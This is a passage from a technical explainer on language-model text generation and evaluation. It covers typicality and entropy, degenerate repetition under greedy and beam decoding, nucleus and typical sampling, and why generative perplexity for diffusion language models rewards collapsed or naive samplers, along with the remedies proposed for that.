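| 0 | 15.2 bits | 1 | 0.003% |
| 5 | 31.0 bits | 7.5 × 10⁷ | 3.4% |
| 10 | 46.9 bits | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 13.2% |
| 15 | 62.7 bits | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 3.3% |
| 20 | 78.6 bits | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.1% |

Any one sequence with 10 tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable than all heads, but there are 17 trillion such sequences. About three quarters of the time, the number of tails is between 7 and 13, which puts the sequence's surprisal within 10 bits of the entropy.

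The typical set collects the sequences whose average surprisal is close to the entropy per toss, H:

| −(1/n) log₂ p(x) − H | ≤ ε

Here n is the number of tosses and ε is a small tolerance. However small the tolerance, a long enough sequence of tosses almost certainly falls in this set, which contains roughly 2^(nH) sequences. For 100 tosses, that is about 2⁴⁷ of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. The all-heads sequence has 0.152 bits per toss and H is 0.469, so the sequence is outside the set for any tolerance below 0.317, however many tosses there are.

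All heads is still the best bet for one exact sequence. A sequence can also have the right surprisal and still be abnormal. For example, 90 heads followed by 10 tails has exactly 46.9 bits, but anyone who saw it would suspect that the coin had changed.

Text can be too probable to be typical. If real text averages 3.6 bits per token under a good model, a long passage averaging 0.6 bits is atypical, and so is one averaging 6.6 bits. Generative perplexity penalizes only the 6.6-bit passage, and the single most probable text gets the best possible score.

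### Repetition when a program maximizes probability

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, measured this on GPT-2 Large, a base model with 762 million parameters. They gave it openings of up to 40 tokens from web documents it had not trained on, and compared sets of 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens. Beam search looks further ahead than greedy decoding by keeping several of the most probable partial texts (16 here) at each step, as it extends them one token at a time. GPT-2 Large also scored the continuations. The bits per token in the table are the base-2 logarithms of the perplexities.

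| Source of the text | Perplexity | Bits per token | Texts that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 3.63 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 0.58 | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 0.57 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens | 6.88 | 2.78 | 0.78% |
| Sampling from the full distribution | 22.73 | 4.51 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling (p = 0.95) | 13.13 | 3.71 | 0.36% |

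A text counts as ending in a loop if it ends with the same phrase at least three times in a row. One continuation from a wider beam search began as a news story about unicorns and got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university.

Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of a phrase rises each time the text repeats it, for most phrases they tried, even randomly chosen ones. Once a loop has started, its next token is usually the most probable one, so greedy decoding tends to continue the loop.

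A better search would not have helped, because human text was on average far less probable per token than the text beam search had already found. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) notes that in machine translation, the most probable output is often the empty string. A 20-token sentence with 1 bit per token has a probability of about one in a million. If the model gives a probability of one in a thousand to stopping immediately, the empty translation is about a thousand times more probable than that sentence, although 99.9% of samples would contain some text.

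Sampling from the full distribution has the opposite problem, producing text that is less predictable than human text. A perfect model's samples would have the same average surprisal as human text, but GPT-2's samples averaged 4.51 bits per token, against 3.63 for human text. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together get too much probability. If unsuitable tokens make up 0.5% of the probability at each step, a 200-token passage has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and the model then has to continue from the mistake. Training on cross-entropy does little to prevent this because, as with model A above, forward KL penalizes invalid text only lightly.

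Nucleus sampling, which the same paper introduced, cuts off the tail. It keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales them to add up to 1, and samples from them. In the toy vocabulary above, a p of 0.9 keeps "all", "the" and "your" (0.44 + 0.33 + 0.15 = 0.92) and drops "that". The set shrinks when a few tokens hold most of the probability and grows when many continuations are plausible, whereas a fixed cutoff of 40 tokens is too wide in some contexts and too narrow in others.

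### Is surprisal near the entropy what readers want?

Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that people avoid stating the obvious, so their writing keeps moving to less predictable, more informative words. They doubted that larger models trained on the same objective would solve the problem. The coin example suggests that the problem can arise without any flaw in the model, since even a perfect model of the coin gives its highest probability to a sequence that hardly ever occurs.

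Meister and colleagues turned this into a testable claim, the expected information hypothesis, which says that text seems human-like when its total surprisal is close to the entropy of natural language, and unnatural when it is much higher or lower. Part of this would be true of any source, because real text has about the same average surprisal as samples from a model that fits it well, whether or not people aim for a particular rate of information. Showing that readers prefer text near this value requires evidence from readers.

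The researchers generated stories with a fine-tuned GPT-2 and news summaries with BART, using a range of decoding methods. For each method and task, five people rated 200 texts. The researchers estimated the entropy for each prompt from 100 samples. The surprisal of human-written texts and the best-rated generated texts clustered around the entropy, while the worst-rated generated texts tended to have much lower surprisal. Texts whose surprisal was within one standard deviation of the entropy had significantly higher average ratings than the rest.

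This is good evidence against text that is too probable, but weak evidence about text that is too improbable. Fewer than 5% of the rated texts were above the interval, since most decoding methods favour probable tokens. Low surprisal also usually comes with repetition, and the ratings cannot separate the effects of the two.

The theorem behind the typical set assumes that the source is stationary, meaning that its rules do not change with position, and ergodic, meaning that a single long sample reveals all its statistics. Language models generally satisfy neither condition. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) relies on a result that requires neither. For a long text sampled from a model, the average surprisal is almost certainly close to the average of the model's entropy at each step of that text. The surprisal at each step differs from the entropy by an amount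 that is zero on average, so over many tokens the differences largely cancel.

*Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel et al., 2022) applies the idea to single tokens. At each step, the method computes the entropy of the next-token distribution and ranks tokens by how close their surprisal is to it. It keeps the closest tokens until their probabilities add up to at least a threshold τ, then samples from those. In the toy vocabulary, the entropy is 1.75 bits. The word "the" has a surprisal of 1.60 bits and "all" has 1.18, so "the" ranks first. With τ = 0.2, one of the paper's settings, the method keeps only "the" and discards "all", the most probable word.

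On stories from a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, this setting got the highest average human rating, 4.15, compared with 4.12 for human-written stories and 4.09 or 4.13 for nucleus sampling, depending on the threshold. Each rating has a standard error of 0.02, and the differences are too small to show that typical sampling is better. Its MAUVE score was only 0.78, compared with 0.95 for nucleus sampling. With τ = 0.95, MAUVE rose to 0.96 and the repetition score was 0.31, which is better than top-k sampling's 0.35 but no better than nucleus sampling's 0.30 at its higher threshold. Locally typical sampling therefore works about as well as nucleus sampling, which does not rely on a theory of communication.

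*Mirostat*, an earlier method, keeps the perplexity of the text near a chosen target by adjusting how many top-ranked tokens it samples from as it generates. Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) report that without such control, a strict cutoff makes perplexity fall as the text gets longer, until the text repeats itself, while a loose cutoff makes perplexity rise until the text is incoherent.

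### What has changed with newer models

Most of these experiments used GPT-2, but most people now use post-trained models. Yang and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, open models released in 2023 and 2024, on tasks that included exam questions, news and stories. They measured the branching factor, which is the exponential of the model's average entropy per token. Like perplexity, it can be read as a number of equally likely options.

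Post-training reduced the branching factor two- to fivefold overall. At the start of a response the drop could be much larger, for example from 12 to 1.2 (3.6 to 0.26 bits per token). With so few plausible options left, the method of choosing among them matters less, which helps explain why post-trained models are less sensitive to the decoding method.

With a post-trained model, the most probable text can also be typical. If a coin lands heads 99.9% of the time, 100 tosses come up all heads about 90% of the time. But such text is typical of the model's own output, and it can still be far from the variety of human writing.

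Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training mostly steers a model onto narrow paths that the base model already contained. When they gave base models a short opening in the style of a post-trained model, the branching factor dropped quickly. It also usually fell as the text went on, in both base and post-trained models, though inserting unexpected text raised it again. Base models still have the older problem with the tail, and these experiments used nucleus sampling at 0.9 partly to keep their text coherent. The reported figures therefore describe distributions with the tail already removed.

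### Good likelihood with bad samples, and the reverse

Decoding is only one reason a model with a good validation loss can write badly. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) argue in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* that likelihood and sample quality are largely independent in high dimensions. They wrote about image models, but the argument applies directly to text.

A model can produce good samples and still assign a poor likelihood to new text. For example, a program that stores its training documents and prints one at random produces fluent text, but its loss on a new document is infinite because it gives zero probability to anything it has not stored.

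For the other direction, take a good model g and a source of pure noise r. Before writing each text, a program uses g with probability 1% and r with probability 99%. The probability that this mixture gives to any text x is at least the share that comes from g:

−log₂ [0.01 g(x) + 0.99 r(x)] ≤ −log₂ g(x) + log₂ 100

The mixture writes noise 99% of the time, but its total surprisal on any text is at most 6.6 bits higher than the good model's, however long the text is. On a document of 1,000 tokens, this adds less than 0.007 bits per token, which would raise a perplexity of 12.38 to about 12.44. The 6.6 bits is −log₂(1 − m) with m at 99%, the same formula that gave the forward divergence of a model with a share m of invalid output.

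The trick works because the program chooses between g and r once per text. If it chose again for every token, the loss could rise by as much as 6.6 bits per token, which would make the problem immediately obvious.

The mixture can also be useful despite its terrible samples. Suppose the noise is uniform over 50,000 tokens. Each token then has 15.6 bits under r, while a typical real token has about 3.6 under g, so each real token in the prompt shifts the odds towards g by about 12 bits. The odds start at 99 to 1 against g, but after one real token they are about 40 to 1 in its favour, and after two they are above 100,000 to 1. The mixture therefore continues a real prompt almost exactly as g would. Theis and colleagues make the same point about classifying images and filling in missing pixels, and conclude that a model should be evaluated on the task it is meant for.

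Replacing the noise with the stored documents gives a mixture that writes flawless text 99% of the time, even if g writes badly, so looking at samples would not reveal how poor g is. The mixture's loss is again at most 6.6 bits per text higher than g's.

The mixture argument proves that likelihood and sample quality can diverge, but not that they usually do. No developer would build such mixtures, and the conflict is much milder in practice. Theis and colleagues mention a study in which models with better likelihoods also produced image patches that fooled people more often, though all of those models had the same training objective. More recently, *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) reports that image generators with better likelihoods often have slightly worse FID scores (the Fréchet distance between features of real and generated images). Yet among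 several models with similar likelihoods, the paper's own model had both the best likelihood and the best FID.

One remedy is to grade the samples one at a time, as *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) proposes. A model that writes noise 99% of the time then has an error rate of 99%.

### Likelihood as a detector of unfamiliar inputs

If a model gives high probability to data like its training data, a low probability might be a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this on image models in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained one model, Glow, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then measured its surprisal on photographs of house numbers.

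| Images | Average surprisal under the model trained on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 bits per pixel value |
| CIFAR-10, new images | 3.464 bits |
| House numbers | 2.389 bits |

The warning would have gone off for the wrong images. Over the 3,072 pixel values in each image, the average house number had about 3,300 fewer bits of surprisal than the average new image of the kind the model was trained on. The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so the gap was not due to a few odd images. The same thing happened with two other kinds of image model, and with a Glow trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. However, a model trained on house numbers gave the CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers.

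Splitting cross-entropy into entropy and divergence helps explain the result. The average surprisal of a model q on images from a different source s is H(s) + KL(s‖q). House numbers are simple images with low entropy. A Glow trained on them reached 2.057 bits per value, so their entropy can hardly be higher than that. The CIFAR-10 model's errors therefore add at least 0.33 bits per value to its surprisal on house numbers, or about 1,000 bits per image. The model fits house numbers badly, but their entropy is so low that its average surprisal is still lower on them than on CIFAR-10 images.

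Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, responded with a test that flags a batch of inputs if their average surprisal is too far above or below the model's entropy. They estimated the entropy from the training images and set the limits using held-out images of the same kind. The lower limit matters for inputs like an all-black image, which had the highest likelihood of any input tested on the clothing model, even though that model was never seen to generate one.

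The test is more precise when surprisal is averaged over a batch of sequences. For the coin, the standard deviation is 9.5 bits for one sequence of 100 tosses and 0.95 bits for the average over 100 such sequences.

The test caught several of the difficult cases, but its success on the same pair of image collections varied drastically between models. It also cannot detect foreign inputs that happen to have the right surprisal, like the 90 heads followed by 10 tails. Typicality may not be the whole explanation either, since Choi and colleagues had already considered it and decided that it was not a crucial factor.

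For language models, a long document that repeats one meaningless phrase is a close counterpart to the all-black image. The phrase becomes more probable each time it repeats, even if it is random, so the document can end up with a very low perplexity. A filter that discards only documents with high perplexity would keep it, but one that also discards documents with very low perplexity could catch it.

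Low surprisal can also hide a failure on an input that looks familiar. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) asked language models, including Google's open model Gemma 3 4B, to copy binary strings. One string was all zeros and the other was all zeros except for a final one. As the strings got longer, the probability of copying the second string correctly fell sharply, while its perplexity moved towards that of the first, so a check for high perplexity would have missed the failure. The results for Gemma were noisy but followed the same trend.

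## How generated text can score well on perplexity without making sense

Researchers usually compare diffusion language models by how predictable their output is to another language model. Predictable text isn't always good, as the loops from greedy decoding showed. A generator can get an excellent score with text that repeats itself, never varies or makes no sense.

### Why diffusion models need a different score

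A diffusion language model starts from a sequence of masked or random tokens and updates many positions at once, over a series of steps, until a clean text remains. Its main attraction is that it may need fewer steps than the text has tokens, but the probability it gives to a particular text is very hard to calculate. An autoregressive model writes from left to right and reaches each text by a single route, so by the chain rule the text's probability is the product of the probabilities along that route. A diffusion model can reach the same text by many routes, and the text's probability is the sum over all of them. If a model fills in one masked position per step, it can produce a text of three tokens in six different orders. For a text of 1,024 tokens, the number of orders has 2,640 digits. Other diffusion models work on continuous vectors and convert them to tokens at the end, which turns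 the sum into an equally difficult integral.

Researchers can calculate an upper bound on the loss instead, but the gap between the bound and the true loss varies from model to model. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open CDLM*, construct two models with bounds of 2 and 3 nats whose true losses are 1.9 and 0.5, so the bounds rank them in the wrong order. When they reduced the spread of the noise in the calculation by 1% for a trained model, LangFlow, its reported perplexity rose from 34.7 to 37.4, although the model had not changed. But if a diffusion model's bound is below the exact loss of an autoregressive model on the same text, its true loss must be lower too.

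Many papers therefore report generative perplexity. The diffusion model writes a set of texts, and a fixed autoregressive model, the scorer, supplies the probabilities. The scorer is typically GPT-2 Large. Franca and Tong describe the change from validation loss as two substitutions, where P is the distribution of real text, G is the generator and R is the scorer:

E over P of [−log G(x)] → E over G of [−log P(x)] → E over G of [−log R(x)]

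The generator now supplies the text instead of the probabilities, and the scorer stands in for the unknown distribution of real text.

### Entropy plus divergence

The result is still a cross-entropy, so it splits in the same way as the training loss:

log(generative perplexity) = [H(G) + KL(G‖R)] / L

L is the number of tokens in each text. The entropy term in a validation loss is the entropy of the real text, so it is the same for every model. In generative perplexity, it is the generator's entropy, which the generator can reduce by producing less varied text.

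Suppose only four texts are possible, and the scorer gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

| Generator | H(G) | KL(G‖R) | Total | Perplexity per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the scorer exactly | 1.75 bits | 0 | 1.75 bits | 3.36 |
| Drops the two least probable texts | 0.92 bits | 0.42 bits | 1.33 bits | 2.52 |
| Always writes the most probable text | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2.00 |

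In each successive row, the generator diverges further from the scorer, but its score improves because its entropy falls by more than its divergence grows. The last row has the best possible score, since an average surprisal cannot be lower than the surprisal of the most probable text. The generator's loss of variety is called collapse. Even if the scorer modeled human writing perfectly, a generator that matched it exactly would score worse than one that had collapsed to the scorer's most probable text.

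Partial collapse also improves the score. If a generator matches the scorer, replacing 10% of its output with copies of the most probable text lowers the average surprisal, and each further 10% lowers it by the same amount.

Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, use the same formula to show how sensitive perplexity is to entropy. If the divergence stays the same and the entropy falls by δ nats per token, the perplexity shrinks by a factor of e^δ. A drop of 0.1 nats cuts it by about 10%, and a drop of 0.5 nats by 39%. They compared three diffusion models (MDLM, Duo and CANDI) at temperatures between 0.875 and 1, and found that adjusting the temperatures, without retraining the models, was enough to reverse the ranking.

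### What unigram entropy leaves out

Papers usually report unigram entropy alongside generative perplexity to catch repetitive output. Unigram entropy is the entropy of the token frequencies within each text, averaged over all the texts. A text that repeats a single token has an entropy of zero. Pynadath and colleagues measured real text from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that is the usual training data for small diffusion models, and found a mean of 5.43 nats, with most texts between 5.2 and 5.7.

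Unigram entropy ignores the order of the tokens, so a scrambled article has the same unigram entropy as the original. It also doesn't compare one text with another. If a generator prints the same article every time, its entropy H(G) is zero, but the unigram entropy of its output is the same as the article's.

Jiang and colleagues tested this with 512 passages from OpenWebText, each 1,024 tokens long. They picked the passage with the lowest perplexity among those with above-average unigram entropy and copied it 512 times. Generative perplexity fell from 15.14 for the real passages to 6.43 for the copies, and unigram entropy rose from 5.443 to 5.735 nats. Both scores improved, although the collection now contained only one text.

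They also prove that at most three texts are enough to match both scores of any finite collection, provided all the texts have the same length. If each text is plotted as a point, with average surprisal on one axis and unigram entropy on the other, the collection's scores are at the centre of gravity of the points. This centre always lies inside or on the edge of a triangle whose corners are three of the points, so a generator can match the scores by writing only those three texts in the right proportions. Such a generator has an entropy of at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, for an entire text. Collecting more samples doesn't help, because it only gives more precise estimates of the same two averages.

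### Four samplers that learn nothing about language

Franca and Tong built four text generators that need only counts of tokens and phrases from the training data. The generators require no training and never use the scorer.

- **Top-k IID** draws every token independently from the k most common ones, according to their frequencies. It keeps the frequencies of common tokens and nothing else.
- **Mirror-k** draws half a text in this way, then copies it to make the second half. Each position still has the same token frequencies as in Top-k IID.
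- **Periodic-k** prints the k most common tokens in order of frequency, then starts again, until the text is long enough. Every text it writes is identical.
- **Phrase bank-m** strings together five-token phrases drawn at random from the m most frequent ones. Each phrase is real, but consecutive phrases have nothing to do with each other.

Franca and Tong compared these samplers with trained models on OpenWebText, using 1,024 texts from each. The table lists all four samplers and some of the trained models, ordered by generative perplexity. Self-BLEU measures how much the texts in a collection overlap, and equals 1 when they are all identical.

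| Source | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy (nats) | Self-BLEU | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.050 | 1.000 |
| CoBit-M (diffusion) | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.545 | 0.307 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
| Plaid (diffusion) | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.051 | 0.896 |
| Autoregressive baseline | 35.3 | 5.58 | 0.047 | 0.925 |
| Mirror-5000 | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.053 | 0.006 |
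| Phrase bank-5000 | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.276 | 0.010 |
| Top-64 IID | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.144 | 0.004 |
| MDLM (diffusion) | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.044 | 0.827 |

Periodic-400 opens with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to", "of" and "and", and continues in the same way. Its generative perplexity is better than that of Plaid, a diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters, and far better than that of the autoregressive baseline. Even Top-64 IID, which draws common words at random, scores better than MDLM.

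Repetition explains the success of Periodic and Mirror. Repeated text is easy for GPT-2 Large to predict, as in the decoding loops above, so the tokens have high perplexity on the first pass and very low perplexity on later ones. Because perplexity is a geometric mean, the later passes can offset the first. If the second half of a Mirror text had a perplexity of 1, the first half could have a perplexity of about 1,660 and the whole text would still score 40.8.

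Unigram entropy can help detect these samplers. Top-64 IID and the phrase bank are well below the normal range for real text, and Periodic-400 is above it. But a shorter list brings Periodic into the range. With lists that gave a unigram entropy between 5.18 and 5.64 nats, its generative perplexity was between 4.73 and 7.14, much lower than that of real text. A shorter list also repeats more often within 1,024 tokens, so the change that brings the entropy into the normal range lowers the perplexity further.

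The effect is even larger on LM1B, a collection of news sentences that Franca and Tong cut into texts of 128 tokens. Periodic-64, which goes through its list exactly twice, had a generative perplexity of 29.4, compared with 56.9 for real text and 72.1 for the best diffusion model. Pynadath and colleagues point out that the makers of LM1B shuffled its sentences, so even the real text isn't coherent from one sentence to the next. This probably accounts for part of the real text's high perplexity and makes its score easy to beat.

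MAUVE was at most 0.010 for all four samplers on both datasets.

### Trained models with the same problem

Trained models can have the same problem as Periodic-400, which nobody would publish as a language model. Of the 12 trained models on OpenWebText, CoBit-M had the best generative perplexity and a normal unigram entropy, but the worst average rank on six measures of distance from real text. This is because its samples were too similar to one another. Its Self-BLEU was 0.545, while most of the other trained models scored below 0.08.

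Franca and Tong selected one of CoBit-M's texts at random. It contains the same run of headlines twice, including one about a Vietnamese airline that planned to open flights to the US. Part of that headline also appears in the phrase bank, so it must be among the 5,000 most frequent five-token phrases in the training data. CoBit-M had evidently learned to reproduce boilerplate that many of the web pages share.

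More computation can make the problem worse. When Franca and Tong increased the number of refinement steps, the generative perplexity of CoBit-M and of another diffusion model, ELF-B, fell while their energy distance from real text grew. CoBit-M's texts became more similar to one another, and ELF-B repeated more tokens within each text. Jiang and colleagues ran an ELF model for 1,024 steps and got a generative perplexity of 7.30, about half that of real text. The model's output had a MAUVE score of 0.006, as low as the naive samplers' score, and contained 20% of the distinct words in a sample of real text, compared with 54% for an autoregressive model.

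A numerical error can have the same effect, as Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported in *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models and Exploit Inaccurate Categorical Sampling*. To sample a token, a program often adds random noise to the log-probability of each option and picks the option with the highest total. In theory this noise has no upper limit, but with ordinary 32-bit random numbers it cannot exceed about 16.6, so an option that needs more noise than that to have the highest total is never picked.

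The limited noise hardly affects a model that draws each token once. But a masked diffusion model takes many small steps, and at each step the most probable option for a position is usually to stay masked. With limited noise, an improbable token is rarely chosen over that option. This has much the same effect as lowering the temperature, so the text becomes less varied and its generative perplexity improves. Using 64-bit numbers largely removes the error.

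Scores from different papers are hard to compare for this reason. For MDLM with 1,024 steps, Franca and Tong measured a generative perplexity of 110.5, while Jiang and colleagues measured 42.25. The samples with the lower perplexity also had lower unigram entropy (5.28 nats against 5.64) and a lower MAUVE score (0.640 against 0.827). A reduced effective temperature would produce this pattern, though neither paper identifies the cause.

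Even a real improvement is hard to interpret. In *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion*, von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model that can replace tokens it has already written. Rounds of self-correction lowered its generative perplexity by up to 55%, as scored by the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2. In one example, the model replaced "France" with "Mexico" in "Mexico City is the largest city in France", which is clearly better. In the next sentence, it changed a population of 22,752,000 to 22,000,000, which is more predictable but not obviously more accurate. A 55% fall in perplexity is 0.8 nats per token, and we can't tell from the score alone how much of that came from fixing mistakes and how much from choosing more predictable words.

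### Why grading one text at a time rewards collapse

The problem is not limited to perplexity. Let s(x) be any score for a single text, whether it comes from a formula, a model judge or a human reader. The generator's average score is:

E over G of [s(x)] = Σ G(x) s(x) ≤ max s(x)

A generator's average score cannot exceed the highest score of any single text, so the generator does best by always writing a text with that score. Generative perplexity is the case where the score s(x) is log R(x). A better judge changes which text scores highest, but writing that text every time is still optimal. The same applies to pairwise comparisons against fixed opponents, because a text's expected number of wins is then a score for that text.

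Franca and Tong asked four language models to judge pairs of complete texts on readability, coherence and overall quality, in 16,560 matches that showed every pair in both orders. They then converted the results to Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players from their wins and losses. Three of the judges put every naive sampler below every trained model, but the fourth did not. Nemotron, the most decisive judge, gave Periodic-400 a rating of 679, compared with 2,553 for real text and 2,026 for Plaid.

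The fourth judge, MiniMax-M3, returned a tie in 93% of its comparisons, usually on the grounds that both texts were bad. This left so few decisions that its ratings were close to noise, and they placed Top-64 IID above the autoregressive baseline. DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 Nano returned ties 58% of the time, and Nemotron 22%.

Nemotron could detect nonsense but not collapse, because comparing two texts at a time doesn't reveal that hundreds of others contain the same headlines. It ranked CoBit-M third among the trained models, slightly above the autoregressive baseline, although CoBit-M was last on average in distance from real text.

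Nine people also compared texts from the 12 trained models and real text. Franca and Tong left out the naive samplers because their text was obviously incoherent. Each source appeared in only 41 to 49 of the 300 comparisons they kept, so small differences in rating mean little. The human ranking agreed moderately well with Nemotron's (rank correlation 0.67).

The raters saw only the first 35 words of each text, which is enough to judge grammar and local sense but not whether a whole article is coherent. They rated ELF-M and Plaid above real text, which ranked third. Nemotron scored the complete texts and rated real text far above the output of every model. The difference in length may explain part of this disagreement, but the judges also differ.

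A score can penalize collapse only if it compares the generator's texts with each other or compares the whole collection with real text. Energy distance, for example, subtracts the average distance between two generated texts. When a generator has collapsed to a single text, that average is zero, so its energy distance stays large even if the text is excellent.

Generative perplexity can still be useful for comparing ordinary models. Among the 12 trained models, it had a rank correlation of 0.90 with Nemotron's ratings, but adding the four naive samplers reduced the correlation to 0.46. Ordinary models get good scores mainly by writing fluent text. Once a good score becomes the goal, developers may choose models and sampling settings that achieve it in other ways, which weakens the correlation, an example of Goodhart's law. The same can happen when developers optimize for a model judge's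 ratings.

### How well the remedies work

**Perplexity–entropy frontiers.** Pynadath and colleagues propose running each model at a range of temperatures and plotting its generative perplexity against its unigram entropy. This gives each model a curve instead of a single point, and researchers can compare the curves at equal entropy or equal perplexity. The reasoning is that cross-entropy is the sum of entropy and divergence, so if two generators have the same cross-entropy, the one with higher entropy has the lower divergence from the scorer.

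The rankings reversed with temperature because each one was based on different points on the same curves. The curves can also reveal real trade-offs. Duo did best when the models matched the median unigram entropy of real text, whereas CANDI did best when they matched its perplexity.

The argument depends on the generator's full entropy, H(G), but the plots show unigram entropy. Pynadath and colleagues acknowledge that this requires assuming both kinds of entropy rank generators in the same order. Periodic violates that assumption because its full entropy is always zero, whatever its unigram entropy. Varying the length of its list produces a curve that crosses the normal range of unigram entropy at a lower perplexity than any trained model in Franca and Tong's benchmark. A frontier would therefore wrongly rank Periodic first.

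The assumption that unigram entropy tracks full entropy can also fail for trained models. CoBit-M's texts overlap with one another about ten times as much as Plaid's, so its higher unigram entropy (5.39 against 5.32) is poor evidence of a higher full entropy. By the frontier rule, CoBit-M should still be closer to the scorer's distribution, because it also has a lower generative perplexity (19.3 against 20.7). Frontiers correct for temperature settings, but they do not detect collapse across texts.

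Subtracting the generator's entropy, H(G), from the cross-entropy would leave only the divergence, but researchers cannot estimate H(G) from samples without strong assumptions. In a benchmark of 1,024 texts that are all different, simple counting gives an entropy of log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits per text, whether the generator can write two thousand texts or billions.

Subtracting the generator's exact entropy from the cross-entropy would not solve everything. It leaves the reverse KL divergence, which can be small even when the generator omits many texts. If a generator omits texts that make up half of the scorer's total probability but is otherwise perfect, the divergence is only 1 bit per text. For a 1,024-token text, that raises the adjusted perplexity by less than 0.1%.

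**Position-wise entropy.** Researchers can estimate the variety at each position instead. For example, they look at the tenth token of every text, compute the entropy of those tokens, do the same for all the other positions and take the average. This catches Periodic immediately, since the tenth token is always the same and the position-wise entropy is zero. Its relationship to the full entropy is exact:

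H(G) = L × H_pos − TC

The total correlation (TC) measures how much the positions depend on each other. If two fair coin tosses always match, each has an entropy of 1 bit, but the pair has 1 bit instead of 2, so the total correlation is 1 bit. In text, grammar, meaning and copying all create such dependence.

Franca and Tong tested an adjusted score that divides generative perplexity by e^H_pos, where H_pos is the position-wise entropy. The adjustment greatly lowers the scores of varied generators but leaves Periodic's unchanged. However, the second half of Mirror's text counts in full towards position-wise entropy even though it adds no variety, and Mirror's adjusted score was better than that of every trained diffusion model. Franca and Tong therefore use position-wise entropy as a separate warning sign and suggest the adjusted score only where older benchmarks require generative perplexity.

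Franca and Tong estimate divergence with two compression programs, without a scorer or an encoder. Encoding real text took 5.94 extra bits per byte with a program fitted to Periodic-400 and 7.85 with one fitted to Top-64 IID, but at most 0.48 with one fitted to any of the trained models.

Mirror ranked behind all the trained models, but by a much smaller margin. Its divergence on OpenWebText, averaged over both directions, was 0.479 bits per byte, compared with 0.456 for CoBit-M. The margin was small because the compression programs look back too short a distance to detect that the second half of a text copies the first.

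Jiang and colleagues propose Kernel Text Discrepancy (KTD), a form of squared MMD that measures the distance between two collections of texts. It uses GPT-2 Large to turn each text into a list of features, based on the model's internal states at all the tokens and at the final one. They tested KTD and MAUVE on real passages they had damaged in five ways, with 1,024 texts in each collection.

| Collection | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy (nats) | MAUVE | KTD |
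|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 14.91 | 5.436 | 0.962 | 0.000 |
| One passage copied 1,024 times | 6.43 | 5.735 | 0.004 | 1.020 |
| One article with names and numbers changed | 5.54 | 5.242 | 0.004 | 0.939 |
| Each text repeats its own first half | 4.62 | 5.263 | 0.052 | 0.246 |
| Unrelated, predictable passages joined together | 11.42 | 5.584 | 0.826 | 0.043 |
| Mixture of repetitive and randomly joined texts | 11.37 | 5.441 | 0.639 | 0.029 |

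All five damaged collections have a better generative perplexity than real text. The mixture also has an almost perfect unigram entropy, because the repetitive texts lower the average and the joined texts raise it. MAUVE and KTD clearly detect the two forms of collapse, but they respond much less to joined passages, such as a text that jumps from Android programming to football.

Each measure misses some kinds of damage. In another test with 128-token texts, Jiang and colleagues cut each text into four blocks and changed their order. MAUVE fell only from 0.960 to 0.954, while generative perplexity rose from 26.0 to 49.6. Generative perplexity can therefore detect a break in continuity that a measure of distance between collections of texts, such as MAUVE, misses.

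KTD also detects rare failures poorly. If a share ε of a generator's output is bad and the rest matches real text, the expected KTD is proportional to ε² and cannot exceed 2ε². With 5% nonsense, the expected KTD is at most 0.005, well below the 0.026 of the best diffusion model in the comparison. Rare failures may also be missing from the sample. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 texts has a 60% chance of not appearing among 512 samples.

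Franca and Tong recommend using a decisive model judge to assess the quality of individual texts, and unigram and position-wise entropy to check variety. To assess the collection as a whole, they add MAUVE, energy distance, the compression-based divergence and gradient moment, which compares the average gradients that real and generated texts produce in GPT-2. Anyone who proposes a new measure should check that it ranks the naive samplers last.

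Some existing measures fail that check. On LM1B, MMD on character sequences ranked Mirror ahead of Duo, the model with the best average rank. On OpenWebText, the Fréchet distance put both Mirror and the phrase bank ahead of CoBit-M. LangFlow's MAUVE on LM1B was too low, at 0.009, since its samples are recognizable English and the samplers' are not. Energy distance and gradient moment did separate all four samplers from every trained model on both datasets.

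The program described earlier that prints stored training documents at random would score almost perfectly on every measure in the set, even though it only copies. Validation loss would reveal the copying, but computing that loss requires the generator's own probabilities, which researchers cannot calculate for diffusion models.

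## How an average over tokens hides wrong ones

Validation loss avoids the problems of generative perplexity because it is measured on text written by people, not by the model. But it is an average over tokens, so a single wrong token can have little effect on it.

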